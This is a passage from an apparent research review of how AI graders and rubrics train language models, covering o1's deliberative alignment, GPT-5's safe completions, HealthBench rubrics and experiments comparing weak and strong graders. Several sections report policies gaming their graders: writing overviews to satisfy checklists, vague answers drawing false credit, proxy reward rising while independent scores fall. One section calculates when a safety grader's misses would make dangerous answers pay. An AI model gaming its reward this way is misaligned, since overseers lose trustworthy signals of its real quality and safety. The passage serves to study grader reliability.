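A blind spot is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though. On the challenging prompts, the automated grader found unsafe content in 28.7% of GPT-4o's answers and 8% of o1's. If the two models were equally unsafe and the grader never flagged a safe answer, it would have had to miss about 72% of o1's unsafe answers while catching all of GPT-4o's. With a smaller gap in detection, the grader would overstate the improvement, but part of it would still be real.

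The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the improvement. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 reasons before it answers, and the models also differ in much of the rest of their training, so some of the improvement might have appeared even with a mediocre grader.

### Separating fine-tuning from reinforcement learning

Guan and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. They found that fine-tuning on the filtered examples gave the model a "strong prior" for safe reasoning, which reinforcement learning then refined. This suggests that the model had learned much of the behaviour before the grader gave it any reward.

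*Beyond SFT* (2025) made a similar comparison on open reasoning models. The researchers used STAR-1, a public set of examples that reason from safety policies, and trained some models by fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning produced the highest safety scores in nearly all categories of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. It also preserved reasoning ability better. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one model scored 49.24 before training, 47.54 after fine-tuning and 49.68 after reinforcement learning. This suggests that a reward adds something that copying examples doesn't. However, the AIR-Bench comparison measured how often models refused, so a model that refuses too readily would also score well.

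The same study measured how uncertain a model was about its next word at points where it reflects on its reasoning. On unsafe prompts, this uncertainty (entropy) was 0.24 for the base model, 0.12 after fine-tuning and 0.09 with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning alone produced most of the drop, which is consistent with Guan and colleagues' account. The researchers interpret the lower entropy as a sign of better-regulated reflection, but it could equally mean that the response is already more settled at those points.

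### Safe completions: the same pipeline with a different target

OpenAI kept most of this pipeline for GPT-5 but changed what it rewarded. As Yuan and colleagues describe, fine-tuning now teaches the model to choose among a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each from 0 to 1. Both graders still receive only the prompt and the final answer. The helpfulness score counts indirect help, so a well-explained refusal with a useful suggestion can score highly.

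Because the scores are multiplied, the safety grader's mistakes benefit the model most when the unsafe answer scores high for helpfulness. Suppose that dangerous instructions would score 0.9 for helpfulness and a fully safe alternative would earn a total reward of 0.5. If the safety grader always gives the instructions 0, their reward is 0. If it misses the violation in some fraction *p* of cases and gives a 1, their average reward is 0.9*p*, which beats the safe alternative once *p* passes about 56%. A grader that missed violations this often overall would be terrible, but an ordinary grader could easily do so on one unusual style of answer. Intermediate safety scores can also favor violations even when the grader makes no mistake. An answer with a minor violation might get 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.54, so the model would learn to prefer it to the safe answer's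 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, identical except for their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and graded four answers to each. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal acts. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because bare refusals get a low mark on that scale.

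The more useful evidence about the grader comes from outside reviewers, who compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. They used their own judgment of safety rather than OpenAI's specification.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
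| Controlled test, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

Safe completions also reduced the share of answers in the lowest safety category by 33% in the controlled test. The reviewers' safety ratings rose slightly. If the model had found a common way to get dangerous answers past its safety grader, the reviewers should have noticed some of them, and their ratings would probably have fallen. This check is weaker for specialist topics, where a reviewer may not know which detail makes an answer dangerous. For biology, Yuan and colleagues used automated grading of answers to 620 prompts. A grader that didn't have the specification rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers and 14.7% of GPT-5's as posing moderate or high harm, but the two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

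The controlled experiment compared two things to reward, though, and showed that OpenAI chose the better one. It didn't vary how accurately the grader applied the rules.

### How deep the gains go

Two studies from 2026 question whether this kind of training changes models as thoroughly as the scores suggest. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had seven reasoning models write policy-based examples, then trained six non-reasoning models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on those examples. In OpenAI's version, the model learns from examples written by a model of its own kind. Pathmanathan and Huang used Meta's Llama Guard to filter the examples, give the rewards in reinforcement learning and judge the final answers.

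Stronger teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. The trained models were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that drew an unsafe answer drew safe ones more than half the time. At the end of the unsafe answers, the trained model's internal state was closer to that of the original, untrained model. The old behaviour seems to have persisted in these cases despite the new reasoning.

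The researchers used this to choose between answers. They generated eight and kept the one whose internal state was least like the original model's. After fine-tuning, this reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three benchmarks. After reinforcement learning the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%, so the model could still be made much safer after training against the grader. The method also lowered scores after fine-tuning, by 7.6% on a maths benchmark and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge. When the researchers instead chose the answer that the model was most certain about, attacks succeeded 46% to 87% more often.

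Llama Guard supplied the failure counts, so it classified these answers as unsafe and would have scored them badly in training too. The failures therefore weren't grading errors in the usual sense, and a more accurate grader wouldn't have removed them. Any unsafe answers that Llama Guard fails to detect are missing from the figures. The researchers also trained small add-on adapters instead of all the models' weights, which may have preserved more of the original behaviour than OpenAI's training would.

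The other study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), tested whether the reasoning has any effect. The researchers gave four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict that outcome from the model's internal state at the first token of its chain of thought. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance.

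Many prompts are easy enough that a sensible model could recognise them at once, so an early prediction doesn't by itself show a problem. The researchers therefore also cut chains of thought short and sampled several answers from each fragment. After only the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Their variance was below 0.2, on a scale where coin flips would average 0.875.

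They then compared the models with reasoning switched on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each setting. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning did change the outcome, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three became more compliant with both, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse. Passages where the model seemed to deliberate and change its mind often made no difference, and about 74% of them came when the answer was already almost settled. Existing safety training methods mostly made the models refuse more, without increasing real deliberation.

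o1's gains could still be real, because training on a specification could change a model's immediate reaction to a request and make it safer even if its reasoning came mostly after the decision. But reasoning that came after the decision would undercut OpenAI's explanation of why the method works and make chains of thought like the ROT13 example less informative than they look. Ri and colleagues did not test o1, and reasoning clearly helps a model that has to decode a request before it can understand it.

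A grader that sees only answers gives the same reward to a considered refusal and a reflexive one, so the reward does not favour deliberation. Ri and colleagues call for training that favours it. Having the grader judge the reasoning would bring back the risk that the model learns to write its reasoning to suit the grader. Their truncation test may suggest a way around this, because it measures whether the reasoning changes the answer without judging the reasoning's content.

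### How much credit the grader deserves

The grader probably accounts for less than half of o1's improvement over GPT-4o. The good examples came from a model that had the rules in its prompt and could already reason about them, and the grader chose among its attempts. Fine-tuning on those examples then gave o1 what Guan and colleagues call a strong prior, so much of the improvement came before the grader's rewards were used in reinforcement learning.

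The grader probably did contribute something in reinforcement learning, since rewards also beat fine-tuning in *Beyond SFT*. It was at least good enough that a long and expensive training run didn't spoil what the model had learned. Safe completions use the same kind of grader, and human reviews of them extend this finding to ordinary requests about illegal acts. The reviews can't show the same for the model's reasons, because the grader never scored those in reinforcement learning.

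Training copies of one fine-tuned model against graders of different quality, with people judging the results, would directly measure how much grader quality matters. Mu and colleagues ran a similar test, with their largest grader as the judge instead of people, and found that weaker graders mainly increased over-refusal. If the same is true of deliberative alignment, grader quality would mainly affect scores on over-refusal tests such as XSTest, where o1 beat GPT-4o by 1.6 points.

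## Expert-written rubrics in medicine and science

The graders described so far apply one safety policy to thousands of prompts. In medicine and science, researchers usually give the grader a separate rubric for each question, which often includes an expert's answer. Some of the best evidence for the reliability of AI graders comes from this work, including a study in which experts judged the trained model's output.

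### HealthBench and its check of the grader

Much of this work relies on HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government version of the test. The grader checks one criterion at a time. A reply's score is its total points, after deductions for faults, divided by the maximum possible.

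In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) translated into Japanese a rubric for a conversation about acute chest pain that was originally in Brazilian Portuguese. One criterion, worth 9 points, required the reply to tell the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. None of the 54 replies they graded, from 18 models, met it. Physicians then changed the number to 119, the Japanese emergency number, and 48 of the same replies met the criterion. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number. One reply from Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84 overall because four of its 25 verdicts changed. The grader seems to have applied the wording correctly both times, so training a policy on the translated rubric would have rewarded it for telling Japanese users to call a Brazilian number.

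OpenAI checked GPT-4.1, its grader, on 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data as 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between the model and a physician.

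GPT-4.1 scored an overall macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always said "met" would score about 0.44. On the same labels, *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on clinical language models, reports 0.672 for physicians scored against their colleagues. GPT-4.1 was therefore slightly better than a typical physician at predicting another physician's verdict. Physicians often disagree, so with two physicians per case, even a grader that got every unanimous case right would score at most about 0.86.

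*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, reproduced this result, getting 0.707 when it repeated the check on 3,000 cases. But OpenAI's check covers only the consensus criteria, which are a small part of the benchmark. In the 2026 study's grading, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. A grader can behave differently on the two kinds. *MeditronFO* found that the open model Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on conversation-specific criteria and stricter on consensus ones.

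Hisada and colleagues did test graders on conversation-specific criteria, adapted for Japan. Their best grader, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with 997 physician verdicts at 0.851, while individual physicians agreed with each other at 0.756. This comparison favours the grader, because a review panel had already settled the physicians' disagreements in the answer key. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which uses machine-written medical rubrics, reports agreement of 0.89 between two physicians but only 0.76 for the grader. Calling a grader as good as a physician therefore tells us little about its reliability unless the physicians agree with each other.

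Some of the disagreement among physicians is avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times higher when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others.

### Rubrics as rewards

While HealthBench is a test, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used similar rubrics to train a model. The researchers at Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. A stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read each question and its reference answer, then wrote a rubric with an average of 7.5 criteria.

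One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, for safety. The rubric's two essential criteria are to apply the formula and to recommend about 150 mEq. Like the criterion about Ottawa, this rubric gives the grader the answer, so if the reference answer is wrong, the grader will reward the wrong dose.

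Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of scoring. In explicit scoring, the grader marks each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit scoring, the grader sees the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and implicit scoring did best overall.

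That is surprising given OpenAI's experience with small yes-or-no questions, but the wording of the pitfalls may partly explain it. According to the paper, pitfalls describe avoiding a fault, so meeting one earns points. Yet its prompt for writing medical rubrics asks for wording such as "Does not mention ...", and the bicarbonate rubric has a pitfall worded this way about the risks of overcorrection. Under explicit scoring with a positive weight, an answer would earn those points by leaving the risks out, whereas a grader giving an overall rating could work out the intended meaning. Pitfalls make up 13% of the medical criteria, so if many were worded this way, the comparison was unfair to explicit scoring.

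Implicit scoring produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, over a plain 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. A smaller experiment, with about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, shows where the medical gain comes from.

| What the grader had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
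|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A machine-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A machine-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12 points. Showing the grader the expert-approved reference answer alone gained nearly 8 of those points. Turning that answer into a list of criteria helped the grader use it better, which added about 4 more.

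No independent grader confirmed the medical gain. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and scored the HealthBench results, although it used physicians' rubrics for the scoring. Using it in place of GPT-4.1 can also change the scores. When Inspect Evals did so, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 instead of the published 0.16, and o3 scored about 0.51 on a sample of 250 conversations instead of 0.60. The science gain was smaller but has better support, because GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice and a grader's judgment can't affect the score much.

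Rubrics seemed to help small graders most. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 clinician-approved answers and had o3 write a worse version of each. Graders of every size preferred the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest improved the most. However, o3 made its versions worse on purpose, and a policy in training is more likely to produce bad answers that look good.

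The researchers also trained policies against graders of several sizes. With Qwen-7B as the grader, the policy scored 26.7% using rubrics and 22.0% using plain ratings. The scores were 25.0% and 24.9% with Qwen-14B, and 26.2% and 25.4% with Qwen-32B. Rubrics therefore raised the score by 4.7 points with the smallest grader, but by less than one point with the next two. Some of this difference is probably noise, because when using rubrics the 7B grader also produced a better policy than the 14B and 32B graders.

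### Checklists for ordinary requests

Most requests to a chatbot have no expert reference answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew criteria from each request instead. Small models produced answers of varying quality to 130,000 requests. Qwen2.5-72B then wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail and weighted each question by importance. The same model graded new answers on each question from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. Where a program could check a requirement, such as including a certain word, they also averaged in the program's result.

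The researchers used these scores to choose a better and a worse answer to each request, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs. This method, direct preference optimisation, uses a fixed set of answers, so it tested the grader less severely than GRPO would have. Even so, early versions of the model sometimes exploited the grader by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, which satisfied many of the checklist items. The researchers fixed this by adding an item to every checklist that required the answer to address the request directly.

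| Benchmark | Before training | Same grader, no checklist | Same grader, with checklist | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

The two middle columns are the most useful because they use the same grader. Training with that grader made the policy worse on every benchmark without a checklist and better on every benchmark with one. An example from the paper suggests why. When the grader judged Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?" without a checklist, it gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

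Five outside benchmarks support the gains, but four of them rely at least partly on other models as judges. The fifth, IFEval, uses programs to test requirements such as formatting, and it shows the smallest gain in the table, 1.3 points. Viswanathan and colleagues mention that their models' IFEval scores varied somewhat between runs. The paper reports no human evaluation of the trained policy.

The study also shows that a grader's agreement with fixed preference labels can reveal little about how well it works in training. On RewardBench, which tests whether a grader prefers the better of two answers, the Skywork reward model scored 98.1 for reasoning and 93.0 for safety, while the checklist method scored 88.5 and 71.4. Yet training with Skywork made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench. On AlpacaEval, training with Skywork worked much better than training with checklists, so the paper's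 title is too strong.

### Research plans judged by experts

The most convincing confirmation comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at Meta trained a model to write research plans, which have no quick test of success. Llama-4-Maverick extracted three things from each published paper: a research goal, a reference solution and a list of features that a good plan would need. Claude-4-Sonnet selected the best ten of these features. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, was given only the goal.

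The grader was a frozen copy of the policy, so it had no more knowledge than the model it was grading, but it had access to the rubric and the reference solution. It also had seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws" and "cost and effort efficient", and could mark a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of them. Since longer plans tend to satisfy more criteria, the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

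Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the model trained on machine-learning papers with plans from the original model. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the judgments. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for two. The average score on a ten-point scale rose from 7.3 for the original model to 7.9 for the trained one. The experts therefore confirmed a moderate gain from training in which a copy of the model did the grading.

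The experts also found that the trained plans had more unnecessary steps and complexity, a fault the grader had missed. As a result, they preferred these plans for feasibility in only 36.4% of judgments, compared with 72.5% for soundness. The grader's scores for cost and effort efficiency had risen during training, while those from Claude-4-Sonnet, which the researchers used as an independent check during development, had fallen.

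Overall scores also diverged after about step 120, when the training grader's scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers think may have inflated the training grader's scores. They used the version from step 100 for the expert study. The 70% result therefore comes from a policy that they stopped training early with the help of a stronger model, although the training reward alone would have favored continuing.

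The researchers also trained on medical papers and on recent preprints from other sciences. Relative gains across the three fields were 12% to 22%, as graded by a jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet. No human experts checked the medical or preprint results. The jury's grades are weaker evidence than expert judgments because its majority verdict agreed only modestly with the experts' on the machine-learning plans (a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance), and one of its models had helped select the rubrics.

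### Who wrote the rubric

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, policies trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did as well as those trained with physicians' rubrics, scoring 35.9% against 34.8%. The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, since physicians on the same project wrote the rubrics for the test. But the reference answers also came from experts, and access to them mattered more than which model wrote the rubrics. When o3-mini wrote rubrics without them, the trained policy scored 32.4%. Replacing o3-mini with other models, from Qwen-7B to GPT-4o, gave scores between 31.1% and 34.2%.

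Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that a machine-written rubric can be worse than no rubric. They asked two models to choose the better of two answers on JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and on PPE, which contains human preferences from a chatbot comparison site.

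| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive decomposition | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

GPT-4o scored below chance on JudgeBench when it used a rubric written from the prompt alone. Ties probably explain part of this, as with Zhang and colleagues' first-draft rubrics. The judge's instructions may explain more. It had to consider only the criterion and ignore its own opinions and outside knowledge, so it couldn't make up for anything the rubric left out. Gunjal and colleagues' implicit grader could make up for such gaps, which may be why even rubrics written without reference answers helped it.

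Shen and colleagues' own method, recursive decomposition, starts with eight sample answers from strong models. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, a model splits that criterion into two narrower ones. The method discards criteria that overlap with others or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. A typical rubric grows from about 7 criteria to 20.

More criteria help only if they measure different things. In a simplified case, where m criteria are equally informative and each pair has correlation ρ, the researchers' upper limit on the judge's error rate falls exponentially with

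m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

which is in effect the number of independent criteria. If ρ is 0.3, 7 criteria are worth 2.5 independent ones and 20 are worth only 3.0. The method therefore gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

The choice of sample answers made a much larger difference. Accuracy was 62.3% when all of them came from GPT-4o and 72.4% when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. Well over half of the method's gain for GPT-4o seems to depend on a stronger model's answers, much as Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics depended on the reference answers. A developer whose model is already the strongest available could not get sample answers from a stronger one.

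Shen and colleagues also trained two small models with these rubrics, using GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a general test with its own criteria, from 77.9% to 82.8%. With simpler machine-written rubrics, it reached 79.2%. Model judges score that benchmark, so no people confirmed the gain. The paper's medical scores are harder to interpret. Qwen3-4B scored 55.9% on the hard part of HealthBench before any rubric training, while Inspect Evals lists 32% for o3, a far stronger model, so the paper's scoring must have been much more lenient than OpenAI's.

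Experts can also edit rubrics instead of writing them. Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 adapt HealthBench criteria to Japanese medicine, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of them from scratch. However, the model started from criteria that physicians had written and was told to leave the weights alone. Physicians did most of the work of removing duplicates, splitting criteria and changing weights. *Health-SCORE* (2026) went further and grouped existing criteria into a short reusable list for training health models. Two experts checked it over several weeks, whereas HealthBench took 11 months.

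Physicians' rubrics also contain mistakes. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a model to look for flaws in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark built from clinicians' real chats. The model flagged 29.6% of the criteria for combining several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid, though according to the paper, such rates can depend heavily on which model does the checking. In the original HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found a rubric that awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and also deducted 10 points for stopping it. Another deducted 8 points for giving the right first-aid instructions, so a grader that applied it correctly would have trained the model to leave them out.

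## Weak and strong graders compared under training

When a policy gets worse under a rubric, either the grader misapplied the rubric, or it applied the rubric correctly and the rubric left something out. A study that trains with one grader and reports one score doesn't show which happened. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an experiment in May 2026 that comes close to separating the two. They trained the same model with a weak grader and with a strong one. Three frontier models then judged the answers with and without the rubrics.

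### The four training runs

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts came from the medical and science parts of RubricHub, a public collection of questions with machine-written rubrics. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs shared every other setting, including 16 answers per prompt and a light KL penalty of 0.01. Each run used a single random seed, so the experiment can't show how much the results would vary across repeats.

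GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed the reference panel. They received the same grading instructions as the training graders, and every model graded all of a prompt's criteria in one call. Before training, the researchers compared several candidate graders with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts per domain.

| Grader | Medical agreement | Medical false positives | Science agreement | Science false positives |
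|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The false-positive figures are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how much of the credit each grader gave was false. By the panel's count, the untrained policy met roughly 30% of the criteria. Out of 100 medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini would then credit about 23 correctly and 10 wrongly, so nearly a third of the credit it gave would be false. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share would be about 15%. In science, the shares would be about 44% for GPT-4o-mini and 17% for GPT-OSS-120B. A grader that rejected every criterion without reading the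 answer would agree with the panel about 70% of the time, only six points less than GPT-4o-mini did in science.

### How false credit grew

To follow the graders through training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. It covers only the criteria that the training grader has newly begun to credit between one checkpoint and the next:

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ all newly credited criteria

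Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria of equal weight. The grader credits 8 at one checkpoint and 13 at the next, including the original 8. If the whole panel rejects 3 of the 5 newly credited criteria, the exploitation rate is 60%. The proxy reward has risen from 40% to 65%, but at most 10 of those 25 points reflect real improvement.

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini, start to end | GPT-OSS-120B, range over the run |
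|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By this measure, about two in three newly credited criteria were false credits by the end of the medical run with the weak grader. The strong grader's false-credit rate stayed flat, not far above the rate expected from its static test.

A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy was learning to exploit its grader. Once a policy stops improving, it newly meets few criteria, so the grader's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit. The panel's score is better evidence. In the weak medical run, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. In the weak science run, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35.

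Training with the weak grader also improved the policy by the panel's standards, and most of that improvement remained at the end of training. The claim in the paper's summary that the proxy gains from weak graders "do not transfer" is too strong, because only the later gains failed to transfer.

HealthBench, with its physician-written criteria, gave a similar picture. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 1,000 of its conversations.

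| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak run peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its improvement (the paper reports 25%, but its scores work out to 19%). Its improvement at the peak was three-quarters of the strong run's best, but a developer who trusted the training reward would have kept training and ended with 60%. The two graders produced similar policies for most of the first 200 steps, so a short training run might not have revealed that one grader was much worse.

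More capable policies also exploited the weak grader. The researchers repeated the medical run using Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters with the same weak grader. The panel scored both models higher than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Another group at Scale AI has since found the same divergence with a newer policy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade its answers every 20 steps. On HealthBench-Hard, the difficult subset of HealthBench, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The science run went worse, with Claude's score on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, falling by more than 20 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant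 bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that a bias that grows as the answers change could.

In an earlier case from mathematics, the static test gave no warning. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small model, fine-tuned to check maths answers, that did well on fixed data. When it was used as the grader in training, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's, the policy's accuracy dropped, and the run eventually collapsed. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, had looked weak before training. However, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found on a simple task that a grader's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether training will slow down, stall or fail.

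### How far to trust the panel

All these exploitation rates depend on the panel being right when it unanimously rejects a criterion. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain. The scores are macro-F1, scaled to 100.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
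| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, by unanimous rejection | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' labels support the ranking of the two training graders, but they don't justify treating the panel as an authority over the strong one. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as any panel member did, and slightly better than GPT-5.4. When the panel rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, the panel may be no more likely to be right, so the strong runs' rates of 15% to 28% could be too high. They could also be too low, because a criterion isn't counted if even one panel member accepts it, and the panel may share some of the training grader's mistakes. The panel members agree with each other 95% to 97% of the time, much more than their scores against the experts would suggest, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

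The experts also labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, written for other rubrics. Nobody knows how well the panel agrees with experts on answers from a policy trained against a grader for 450 steps. I would still put a lot of weight on the weak runs' decline, because scores on HealthBench, which has different rubrics and a different grader, began to fall at about the same stage.

### Three kinds of false credit

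The graders' mistakes followed a pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that a training grader had credited but the whole panel had rejected, and sorted these errors into three groups.

- **Partly met compound criteria.** The criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies some of them. An answer that tells a patient to stop a drug gets credit for "stop the drug and see a doctor within a day".
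- **Implied content counted as stated.** The answer recommends iron tablets, and the grader credits it with saying that iron deficiency is the likely cause.
- **Loose topical matching.** A criterion requires the answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass in pregnancy. The answer says that pregnancy changes the blood, and the grader accepts it.

In each case, the answer addresses the right subject but does not make the required claim. Better instructions might not have prevented these errors, because the grading prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion with several parts if any part was missing.

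GPT-OSS-120B made fewer grading errors than GPT-4o-mini, but the mix of errors was about the same. A policy that has learned to write vaguely relevant sentences for a weak grader would therefore probably get some false credit from a strong one too. The similarity also suggests that the wording of the criteria causes some of the errors, since compound criteria encourage any grader to give partial credit.

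The sorting method may have exaggerated the similarity. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each error, and a smaller model classified the sentences. The instructions told GPT-5.4 that the grader had been fooled and asked for a purely structural reason with no mention of medicine or other content. If GPT-4o-mini had accepted a claim because it didn't know enough medicine, the error would probably have been labeled loose matching.

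### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers looked for a warning sign that needs no grader. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then measure how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

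gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

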